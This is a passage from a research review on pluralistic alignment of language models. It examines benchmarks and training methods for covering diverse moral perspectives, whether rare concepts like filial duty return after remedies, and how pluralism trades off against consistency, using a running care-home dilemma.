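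That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so each comparison kept the human scores for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, which the paper also gives, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The scores are so close that small errors easily change the order, but a developer who uses the automated version to choose between models needs the order to be right.

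OvertonBench may also miss differences in framing. Someone who objects to the care home because of the promise will probably also agree that the father will be lonely there, so the voting could group the objection about the promise with the one about loneliness. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* divides people's free responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers, which should preserve more of their reasons. It also reports that models cover fewer perspectives once a user reveals a belief. A daughter who writes that she is sure she did right may therefore get fewer objections than one who only asks whether she did.

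Automated counts of viewpoints need particular care. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, "I know you promised, but what counts is that he is safe" is a concession, but a careless judge could count it as presenting the objection based on the promise.

### Training for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train models to present many perspectives without being instructed to. Their method, OP-GRPO, uses the same kind of reinforcement learning that Zhang and colleagues use to train for steerability. The hard part is scoring free text against a reference set.

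The reference perspectives come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations for which a language model wrote the relevant values, rights and duties and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and had models add perspectives until each situation had at least five. The scoring then works as follows:

1. A similarity estimator turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples so that sentences with the same perspective score as more similar than sentences with different ones.
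2. A perspective in the answer matches a reference only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold. Both then leave the pool, and the matching continues with the rest.
3. The coverage reward, worth up to 1.5 points, depends on the share of reference perspectives with a match.
4. The uniqueness reward, worth up to 0.3 points, depends on the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another. A consistent format earns up to 0.2 more.

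Suppose an answer to the care-home case gives the first three reference positions and then repeats the one about loneliness in other words. Its coverage is 3/5, because the repetition matches a position already counted, and its uniqueness is 3/4.

The table compares small models after this training with the same models prompted to give several perspectives. The first two columns of figures give a separate classifier's estimate of the average probability, in percent, that an answer expresses a reference perspective. The last two give scores on an adapted, automated version of OvertonBench.

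| Model | ValuePrism, prompted | ValuePrism, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

On ValuePrism, all four trained models scored higher than GPT-5.4, which is far larger. On OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people, they gained only 0.03 to 0.09 and still scored below GPT-5.4. Much of what the small models learned may therefore be specific to the kind of perspective in ValuePrism. A language model wrote those perspectives, so the trained models earned no coverage reward for expressing a concept it left out. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

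The uniqueness reward mostly affected how long the answers were. Removing it from the training of Qwen2.5 3B hardly changed coverage, but the answers kept getting longer and became more repetitive.

The method requires the model to introduce each perspective by name, which should help with moral concepts, since an answer about filial duty must state that concept openly. But before comparing sentences, the method masks words that occur often in the question, so that shared topic words don't inflate the similarity. A question about a broken promise may well repeat the word "promise", and masking it would remove the clearest sign that a sentence frames the issue in terms of promises.

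### What the laboratories ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from an earlier version, which tell the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Users can override both. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that the model must not steer people by emphasising some key perspectives and omitting others. This ban resembles Overton pluralism, while the rule about the opinion spectrum is closer to steerable pluralism. Neither resembles distributional pluralism, which would require the model to match how often people hold each view.

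In Maginative's climate policy example, an answer should include economic and environmental arguments, which are different kinds of reason. In its taxation example, an answer should include pros and cons, but a model could draw all of those from a single kind of reason, so flattening could still occur.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Presenting several positions to the daughter and letting her judge would fit that value. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier rules are probably still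 a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the update, 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

Anthropic's Constitutional AI also relies on written principles and, depending on their content, is compatible with any of the three kinds of pluralism.

### False balance

Presenting every position side by side can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem, known as false balance or bothsidesism, and suggest that a model could state the support or certainty behind each position. They noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this. Jang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o describes public opinion better than it simulates it, which is mildly encouraging, although its descriptions were still quite inaccurate.

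A list of moral framings should state how much support each position has, even when no position is fringe. The care-home list contains four objections and one defence, so a reader could mistake it for a four-to-one vote against the daughter. If most people surveyed thought she did right, reporting that would correct the impression.

However, the level of support for a reason may reveal little about how good it is. Low support among experts is usually grounds for doubting a factual claim, but if the daughter reads that one person in 200 would mention filial duty, she may dismiss the objection that matters most to her own family. The figure also depends on who is counted. A concept with 0.5% support in a country could have 40% in one community within it, and she would need both numbers to understand her aunt's anger.

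### Concepts below the threshold

A minimum level of support can exclude a rare concept by definition. Suppose a position needs the support of 5% of people to count as reasonable, and filial duty has 0.5%. The reference set for the care-home case then shrinks from five positions to four. If a model presents only those four, it scores 1 for both coverage and validity. If it also mentions filial duty, its coverage stays at 1 but its validity falls to 0.8.

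The definition leaves some room to avoid this, because an answer that few people accept can still qualify if suggestive evidence supports it. But it is unclear what would count as evidence that a daughter owes it to her father to care for him herself. A good argument might count, but someone would have to judge which arguments are good. Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on expert annotators may be difficult to scale.

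A better option is to count everyone who would agree with a reason when they hear it, not only those who think of it themselves. The definition already refers to people who "would agree". In OvertonBench, participants approved 49% of the statements by people outside their group, so a viewpoint can have many more sympathisers than members. Promise-breaking would probably pass such a poll easily, because almost everyone recognises it as a reason. Filial duty might not, because many people understand the concept but reject it.

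Developers could also define a separate Overton window for each community, so that filial duty is included wherever it is common. Research on this has hardly begun. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four used an undivided population as the reference.

Whichever rule developers choose, a concept can be included only if someone in the survey raises it. About 60 people answered each OvertonBench question, and most samples of that size would include nobody with a view held by one person in 200. For the 45 non-political questions, the statements shown to the earliest voters included eight written by a language model, which could bring the model's own habits back into the reference set.

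### Five positions in one vocabulary

Even a reference set that contains every rare concept doesn't guarantee that an answer will use them. Consider this reply to the daughter:

"Some people would put your father's safety first. Others would worry that he will be lonely, that losing control over his life will distress him, that a broken promise will damage his trust in you, or that he will feel abandoned by his own child."

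The reply seems to include all five positions, but every reason it gives concerns the father's feelings or welfare. The promise matters only because breaking it may hurt him, and filial duty appears only as the chance that he will feel abandoned. If he settles in happily and bears no grudge, all four worries disappear, but the original objections from autonomy, the promise and filial duty would remain.

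Current measures could easily miss the substitution. Someone who objects because of the promise might see it mentioned and rate the reply 4 out of 5. A similarity estimator would probably match "a broken promise will damage his trust in you" with "she broke her promise", since they share a topic and most of their key words. A stricter way to match reasons would be to change the facts of the case and check whether each reason in the reply still applies when the original one does.

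## Whether rare moral concepts come back

A reply can mention the broken promise and still reason only about the father's feelings. So a remedy hasn't restored a moral concept just because the word for it appears more often. Recovery requires four things:

- Appearance: the concept turns up in the model's answers more often than it did before the remedy.
- Aptness: it turns up in cases where it applies and stays out of cases where it doesn't.
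- Effect: the answer's reasons or its verdict depend on it.
- Independence: the model raises it without finding it in the prompt.

If a model mentioned filial duty in every answer about old age, even one about an elderly neighbour, that would show that the concept appears in its answers but not that it affects them. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the facts of a case. For example, if a father releases his daughter from a promise, an answer based on that promise should change.

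A model can use a moral concept more or less independently of the prompt. "Judge this by filial duty" names the concept, while "How would a Confucian see this?" names only the tradition and leaves the model to supply the concept. A plain question names neither, and it is the best test of whether a concept has returned to the answers most people get.

### Reasons given for everyday dilemmas

Russo and colleagues came closest to testing whether rare moral concepts come back. Their count of value mentions also gave early support to the claim of flattening. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and a reason.

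Models may have memorised parts of this forum, and they tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms. They then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. The retelling removed most of the bias toward the narrator. With the original posts, models' verdicts diverged from people's about three times as much when nearly everyone condemned the narrator as when nearly everyone approved. With the retold posts, the divergence was almost the same in both cases.

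Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the researchers compared the percentage of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the percentage of model answers that rated it acceptable. The gap averaged about 25 percentage points for the GPT models. A council that pooled all the models' answers had the smallest gap, at 22 points. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the council's gap was 31 points, and even the better models often gave the same verdict almost every time they judged a dilemma.

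The reasons differed more than the verdicts. The table shows five of the most common values, each as a share of all value mentions.

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models repeated these popular values more often. The other 50 values on the researchers' list of 60 made up 64.8% of people's mentions and 18.4% of the models'.

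All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. Later studies using different measures had similar results. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the 2026 models' reasons were more alike than the annotators' were. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten frontier models and 47 people completed a standard values questionnaire. The models' value profiles correlated with one another at 0.85 to 1, while people's varied widely. On average, the models' priorities were much like people's, though the models gave the values higher scores overall.

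Prompting a model in another language probably doesn't restore a community's own reasons. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that utilitarian reasoning dominated models' moral explanations in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, accounting for 38% to 56% of the weight in each language.

### What the classifier can detect

Russo and colleagues counted values with a program that lists the values in an explanation, which they adapted from *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). That project used GPT-4 to generate the ValuePrism collection, which contains 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had submitted to an earlier system. It then trained smaller models on the collection.

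All three annotators approved 91% of the entries they checked in GPT-4's lists. When asked for missing items, annotators made suggestions only 0.35% of the time, but they couldn't report a missing concept, such as filial duty, if it didn't occur to them. A further check with 613 annotators from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups, though all 613 lived in the United States.

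The classifier learned to predict which values GPT-4 would list for a situation, so it inherits the vocabulary of a tuned model. This is a drawback when the aim is to measure how narrow tuned models are. If it labels unusual human reasons with familiar names, people will look less varied than they are, and the true gap between people and models could be larger than the reported one. Its relevance scores also correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who found a value relevant. Because it learned from situations rather than arguments, it might also list a value that a writer mentions only to dismiss.

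Russo and colleagues set the classifier to output only values, not rights or duties. This matters for the care-home case because promise-keeping and filial duty are duties. ValuePrism contains about 12,800 distinct duties but only 4,200 distinct values, so this setting excluded the most varied part of its vocabulary.

They then used a program to turn the 3,783 value expressions in the explanations into numbers and group similar ones into 73 clusters. These clusters overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09 (well-separated clusters score close to 1). GPT-4o-mini named and tidied them, and five annotators corrected the result, leaving 60 clusters. Zhu and Lazar, who used the same program to compare moral criteria, warn that similarity measured this way does not reliably track moral content.

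The final list includes punctuality, marital respect and parental responsibility, but has no entry for promise-keeping or for what children owe their parents. (The list as printed has only 59 names, and the missing one is presumably honesty, which is among the ten most common values.) An explanation based on filial duty would probably count toward family, loyalty or responsibility. The study is good evidence that models rely on fewer broad values than people do, but filial duty could disappear from a model's answers, or return, without changing any of the study's figures.

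### Dynamic Moral Profiling

The remedy that Russo and colleagues propose, Dynamic Moral Profiling, leaves the model unchanged and varies the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in all the human explanations. Call this set of shares G₀.
2. For each topic, draw a new set of shares, G, from a Dirichlet distribution: G ~ Dirichlet(αG₀).
3. For a dilemma on that topic with N human judgments, sample N value profiles from G. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
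4. Put one profile in the prompt, tell the model to let it guide the judgment entirely, and ask for a verdict and a reason.
5. Repeat with the other profiles and compare the N answers with the N human ones.

For the care-home case, one profile might give loyalty a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and safety 0.2, while the next gives the most weight to autonomy. The profiles do not include the verdicts people reached.

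A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. Here the shares average G₀ over many draws, and α sets how far a single draw strays from it. For a value with an average share g, the standard deviation is

√(g(1 − g) / (α + 1))

At α = 10, which the researchers used, a value with an average share of 2.2% has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, twice its average. Rarer values vary even more relative to their average. One with an average share of 0.5% would fall below 0.1% in about four draws out of five and have a large share in a few topics. Counts from the topic itself would reduce this variation. Russo and colleagues describe the topic shares as fitted, but they give only the formula above.

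The table compares the council of models with profiling. Entropy measures how evenly the explanations of a dilemma distribute their mentions across the values. It is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all values are mentioned equally often.

| Measure | Council or standard model | With profiling | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict gap, all dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points | |
| Verdict gap, low consensus | 31 points | 5 points | |
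| Share of the ten most common values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Verdict gap, 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points | |
| Entropy, 300 new dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The most impressive figure, the fall from 31 points to 5, is weaker evidence than it appears. In the most divided group of dilemmas, between 50% and 60% of people agree with the majority, so a model that answered at random would be off by 0 to 10 points, about 5 on average. Random value profiles could produce a similar split by making the model's verdicts vary. Random answers can't explain the overall result, though, because they would leave a gap of about 25 points across all levels of consensus. Profiling clearly improves the match on dilemmas where most people agree.

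The size of the improvement depends on α. At the other four settings tested, the gap ranged from 11.6 to 18.2 points, still smaller than the council's 22.

The first version of the study, from 2025, tested profiling only on the dilemmas that had supplied the value frequencies. The 2026 conference version adds the 300 new dilemmas, which were not used to build the list of values. On these, most of the gain in verdicts remained, but the gain in entropy halved, from 0.06 to 0.03. The new dilemmas come from the same English-speaking forum, so they do not test the method on a new population.

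### Six broad values or sixty

Russo and colleagues also built profiles from the six moral foundations. In one version, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation. In the other, they used a dictionary of more than 3,000 scored words to estimate the foundations in each explanation. Neither version improved on the council. The researchers conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories.

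This is plausible, since "loyalty" gives a model little guidance in the care-home case. The daughter could be loyal to her father's wishes, to her husband and children, or to a family custom. "Marital respect" is much more specific. If moving from six values to sixty helps, an even finer list might help too, by separating what children owe their parents from everything else under "family".

But the longer list also gives the prompts more variety. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations out of six and 34,220 ways to choose three values out of sixty. More varied prompts should produce more varied verdicts, which would narrow the gap on divided dilemmas whether or not the values were apt. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep all 60 values but shuffle their frequencies, so that punctuality was as common as autonomy had been. If shuffled profiles did nearly as well, variety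 would explain most of the improvement. The comparison also covered only verdicts, so it can't show whether finer values produce better reasons.

### Profiling against the four conditions

Profiling helps rare moral concepts appear, at least when they are broad values. Values that rank below thirtieth among people are almost absent from the models' usual explanations, but they became more common with profiling. There is no evidence on whether this holds for concepts finer than the 60 clusters. Measuring entropy can't settle this, because giving an absent concept a 0.5% share raises entropy by only about 0.005.

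It is more doubtful that the values will fit the dilemma. The method chooses values by topic, so a family dilemma with no promise in it has the same chance of drawing a given value as one about a promise. The prompt then requires the model to rely on whatever values are drawn. A person who cares about punctuality will usually see that it is irrelevant to a decision about a care home, but a model instructed to judge by punctuality may apply it anyway.

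The shift in verdicts is evidence that the profiles changed more than the wording. As the researchers point out, a model could have kept its usual verdict and merely used the new values to justify it. It is still unclear which values caused the shift. Removing one value from a profile while keeping the rest would show whether that value made a difference.

Profiling fails the test of independence because the prompt names every value the model is supposed to use. But it has a practical advantage over ordinary steering, since the user doesn't have to name any values. A daughter who has never thought about loyalty could still get an answer based on it. However, she can get only values on the list, which comes from what users of one forum wrote, simplified by a classifier and a round of merging.

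She would also see just one of the 32 answers. Russo and colleagues therefore tested a version that merges several profiles into a single reply, and 100 people each compared five merged replies with ordinary ones. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the merged replies higher for reflecting several reasonable perspectives (4.46 against 4.11) and about the same for clarity and usefulness. They preferred the merged reply in 258 of the 500 comparisons (51.6%). Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but 500 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

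### Partial evidence from 2026

No published study appears to have tested whether a remedy brings back a specific minority concept, such as filial duty. Several studies from 2026 test part of the question.

*PLURAL* (2026) trained models on preference data from individual countries. Each model moved toward its target country in automated and human evaluations, but the models remained much more alike than the countries are.

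In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort human judgments into groups that share a value and train a classifier to be accurate for every group, including small ones. They report that it preserves minority viewpoints better than earlier methods. But in the version that groups judgments by their written reasons, the classifier receives the group that a person's reason belongs to and predicts the judgment. To recover rare moral concepts, a model has to produce the reason instead.

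In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one from each end of a cultural value scale such as individualism versus collectivism. The training always favoured the same end, and the models soon gave answers from that end by default, even on topics absent from the training. With more training, they also became harder to steer toward the other end.

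To find out why, the researchers described one end of the value and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model failed this recognition test too. It much less often recognised the right answer but didn't give it. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the model's ability to follow requests and mostly left its default answers unchanged.

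Yu and colleagues could still detect broad moral foundations in ordinary tuned models, but Dierking and colleagues' results make repair look less promising. Strong one-sided training can evidently damage a model's ability to recognise a concept as well as its tendency to use it. Dierking and colleagues designed their training to be more one-sided than that of a commercial assistant, so their results show that this damage is possible but not how common it is. Independence also needs its own test, because their repair shows that a model can regain the ability to recognise a view and still not raise it unasked.

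Dierking and colleagues propose a second method, which does act on defaults. The developer sets how often each perspective should appear, an AI judge identifies the perspective in each answer, and training maximises reward while keeping the shares near the target. The prompt doesn't name a perspective, so this method could in principle pass the test of independence. But someone still has to put filial duty on the list of perspectives, and the judge has to recognise it. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explores a way to avoid writing that list by hand. The hypothesis is that pretrained models already contain distinct value profiles for different populations, which a search for internally consistent judgments can bring out without human labels, though someone still has to specify the population.

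### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would start with pairs of rare concepts that people use equally often. For example, two concepts might each appear in 2% of explanations overall and 30% of those from a community that uses them. One concept from each pair would be chosen at random for the remedy's training data, and the other left out. If both reappear in the model's explanations, the remedy's effect extends beyond the concepts it was trained on. Because the paired concepts are equally rare and the choice is random, a consistent difference between included and excluded concepts across many pairs would have to come from the training.

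*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) collects culture-specific concepts from academic sources and marks those with no equivalent in another culture. It uses them to test understanding, but they would also suit a test of whether rare concepts come back.

Holding a concept out of later training means removing paraphrases such as "she owes him that" as well as the words "filial duty". The concept should remain in the base model's training text, since no later reward can raise a probability of zero. The experiment therefore needs an open model with a published base version. The researchers would compare this base version, the ordinary assistant and copies of the assistant given different remedies. One remedy is Spectrum Tuning, which makes some rare answers easier to elicit but can't add answers that have no probability in the base model.

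Each concept needs cases where members of the community say it applies, each paired with a twin in which one changed fact means it no longer does. In the twin of the care-home case, the father has released his daughter from her promise, or the person who moves him is a neighbour. All the models would get the plain question first. Later prompts would name the community, then the concept, and the last would be a recognition test like that of Dierking and colleagues. The prompt at which a model first uses the concept would show how much help it needs.

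Members of the communities should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would mark whether the concept appears, whether it fits the case and whether the conclusion depends on it, and they could also catch caricature. AI judges would be cheaper but look unreliable for this purpose. *SPLIT* (2026) compared AI and human scores for emotional-support replies in English and Ukrainian. The correlation was only 0.198 for empathy and −0.095 for cultural grounding. Participants in OvertonBench already say whether an answer represents their view, but they come from a national sample, which would include few members of a small community.

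The experiment would need a manageable number of answers. Suppose the ordinary assistant uses a concept in 1% of its answers to cases where it applies, and the remedied model uses it in 5%. With 300 answers from each, spread over many cases, the experiment would detect the difference about 80% of the time. Comparing the two partners in a pair would require more answers.

| Result | Likely explanation |
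|---|---|
| The base model uses the concept; the assistant recognises it but doesn't raise it | Post-training left the concept unused |
| The base model recognises the concept; the assistant no longer does | Post-training damaged recognition, which needs repair first |
| The remedied model uses the trained concept but not its held-out partner | The remedy taught a list of concepts |
| The remedied model uses both, even in the twin cases | The remedy adds moral language indiscriminately |
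| The remedied model uses both where they apply, and its conclusions depend on them | The concepts have come back |

Community members will disagree about some cases, so several of them should score each answer. If they agree with one another only 70% of the time about whether filial duty applies, a model that agrees with them 70% of the time is applying the concept about as well as they do.

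## What pluralism costs in consistency

Suppose a remedy works, and an assistant now explains the care-home case by filial duty in one answer out of twenty. Two daughters who describe the same facts may then hear different reasons, and perhaps opposite verdicts. That looks inconsistent, but the word covers five separate things:

- Repetition: the model gives the same verdict when someone asks the same question again.
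- Rewording: the verdict stays the same when only the wording of the question changes.
- Coherence: the model's answers to related questions fit together, as they would if one person held them all.
- Equal treatment: people who bring the same case get the same answer, whoever they are.
- Predictability: the people who oversee the model can tell in advance how it will behave.

The table shows how much each kind of pluralism would weaken each kind of consistency if a developer implemented the pluralism perfectly. It leaves out the additional failures of real models.

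| | Distributional | Steerable | Overton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Strained by design | Strained if the named group disagrees within itself | Hardly strained |
| Rewording | Safe if the proportions hold | Safe if the perspective holds | Safe if the list of positions holds |
| Coherence | Strained if the model matches each question separately | Safe within one perspective | Safe, since the model endorses none of the positions |
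| Equal treatment | Strained by chance | Strained if the model guesses the user's perspective | Hardly strained |
| Predictability | Overall rates are predictable, single answers are not | Depends on the request | Hardly strained |

### The same question twice

Suppose a model is asked repeatedly whether the daughter did right or wrong, and each time it independently answers "wrong" with probability p and "right" otherwise. The chance that two answers contradict each other is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. Even at p = 0.9, five answers all agree only 59% of the time.

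Let p be the fraction of a population that answers yes to a moral question, with the rest answering no. If a model's answers match that split, two answers sampled independently will contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the chance that two people picked at random from the population disagree. Better training can't lower that rate without making the model match the population less closely.

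Matching an average over many questions is less demanding. If people side with the person asking in half of all conflicts, a model could match them by tossing a coin every time, or by always siding with that person in half of the conflicts and never in the rest. Only the coin-tossing model would contradict itself, giving a different answer half the time when a question is repeated.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to stop assistants from siding with users too readily. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, name the people affected by a conflict, write several replies, and judge which replies each person would veto. They then trained the model to prefer replies that nobody vetoed. On open-ended requests for advice, among replies that explicitly took a side, the share endorsing the user fell from 82.6% to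 48.6%, close to the 49.6% in human replies.

The trained model then answered 250 of these requests ten times each, and two answers to the same request agreed 88.6% of the time. It was therefore mostly giving different verdicts on different cases, as people do, rather than choosing at random. The agreement figure is somewhat too high because the formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself, and a judge that picked labels at random scored 67.7%. Correcting for this raises the contradiction rate from about 11% to roughly 18%. On forum posts that ask who was at fault, the corrected rate is about 27%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not report repeat agreement for the untrained model, so it is unknown whether the training raised or lowered it. They also aimed at an overall rate of endorsement, which is a weaker goal than matching people on every question.

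### The same question in other words

A model can vary its answers to a question and still be insensitive to wording, as long as it gives each answer in the same proportion however the question is phrased. The best-known test of consistency on questions about values compares these proportions. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared models' answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across four languages. They also gave some of the questions to 165 people. Their score extends Jensen–Shannon divergence to several distributions, and runs from 0, when all the distributions are identical, to about 0.46, when the answers to a two-option question flip completely.

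On related questions, where a lower score means more consistent answers, people averaged 0.29, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19, and its base version averaged 0.12. The larger models were at least as consistent as people, and base models were generally more consistent than tuned ones. Like people, tuned models were consistent on some topics and inconsistent on others. Llama 3, for example, scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia.

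These scores compare probabilities rather than sampled answers. A model that gives every paraphrase a 50% chance of "yes" gets a perfect 0, although two samples from it would contradict each other half the time. People gave one answer to each question, so any change of mind counted as a complete reversal. The scores therefore favour models over people, and may also favour base models if their probabilities are closer to even. Comparing probabilities is useful for testing pluralistic models, because it does not count deliberate variety as sensitivity to wording.

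Studies that count changed verdicts have to separate the effect of an edit from the variation that appears when a model answers the same question again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures that variation by repeating the original question. Across three runs, the four models it tested gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of 2,939 forum dilemmas. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than repetition alone would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, and changing the format of the prompt often flipped more. Edits flipped verdicts most often on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers already varied. A model trained to vary its answers would look fragile on such tests for that reason alone, unless researchers subtract the variation that comes from repetition.

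Newer models usually keep the same moral verdict when a scenario is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of frontier models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs is a very small test.

Steering may be less stable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist. They asked three versions of a question about each scenario, translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permitted, and checked every pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate was negligible for some combinations of framework and scenario and as high as 78% for others. The three versions stressed slightly different moral tensions,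 so some contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. But a user who asks for a deontologist's view doesn't get a single perspective if one answer forbids all lying and the next permits a kind lie.

### Answers that fit together

The claim that a promise to a parent still binds when keeping it becomes hard is linked to the claim that the daughter in the care-home case did wrong. Suppose half of a population accepts both claims and half rejects both. A model that matches the population's answers to each question separately will accept each claim half the time, with no connection between its two answers.

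| | Accept both | Reject both | Accept only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Half of the model's answer pairs are mixed, a view that nobody in the population holds. The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's is zero on each question alone, but 0.5 over the pairs.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found this problem in two real surveys, one on personal values and one on teachers' confidence in their own work. They compared training on one question at a time with training in which the model sees a respondent's earlier answers. They also tried a combined method:

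1. One model learns how common each answer is.
2. Another model learns from complete questionnaires and generates whole sets of answers.
3. The system changes how often it uses each set until the overall shares match those from the first step.

Suppose the second model accepts both claims in 60 sets out of 100 and rejects both in the other 40. Weighting each accepting set by 0.83 and each rejecting set by 1.25 restores the even split without creating any sets that accept one claim and reject the other.

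The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergences (lower is better) for Qwen3.5-9B on countries absent from its training. "Combinations" means sets of answers to related questions.

| Training | Values, single questions | Values, combinations | Teachers, single questions | Teachers, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| With earlier answers | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
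| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

When the models could see earlier answers, they came much closer to how strongly real people's answers are related to each other, but they matched answers to single questions less well in 11 of the 12 settings tested. The combined method matched combinations of answers best in all 12 settings and usually lost little or no accuracy on single questions. A developer can therefore largely avoid this trade-off, at least for survey options. Free-form moral explanations would be harder to handle because the system would first have to sort them into a fixed set of answers.

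Simpler methods have not solved the problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) simulated how ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives, would answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts better matched the group's answers to individual questions, while a prompt naming the group did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between answers. Neither method reproduced the human pattern.

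Perfect coherence would be the wrong target because real people hold mixed pairs of views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected and that tight ideologies are concentrated among the politically engaged. Models can also be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated respondents were more internally consistent than real ones in 79% of the combinations of model and questionnaire scale it tested. If one person in five thinks that promises to parents are binding but that this daughter did nothing wrong, a faithful model should sometimes combine those views.

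### Treating users alike

A distributional model might give one verdict on a case with probability p and the opposite verdict otherwise. Two daughters who don't know each other but have the same case would then get opposite verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability is the same for one daughter who asks twice, but only she can see that the answers conflict.

Chance at least gives every user the same odds. Steering also treats users equally if they choose the perspective, since the second daughter could have made the same request as the first. But if the system guesses a perspective from what users have written, a religious daughter might get a stricter answer than her secular brother about the same move, even though neither asked for a particular perspective.

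There is little direct evidence on how pluralism affects consistency. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used ten sets of three scenarios, with the scenarios in each set differing only in the demographic details of the people involved. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied within three of the sets without extended reasoning and within one with it. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two to one. This tests whether models judge the people in a story alike, not whether they answer different users alike.

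A more relevant test from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs of posts in which each party to a conflict told their side. The share of pairs in which both narrators were told they were not at fault fell from 62.9% before training to 26.6% after. If the daughter and her angry aunt each consulted an ordinary assistant, both might well be told they were in the right. Considering the views of people outside the conversation made the model treat the two sides more evenly, so pluralism can improve this kind of consistency as well as weaken it.

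### What overseers can predict

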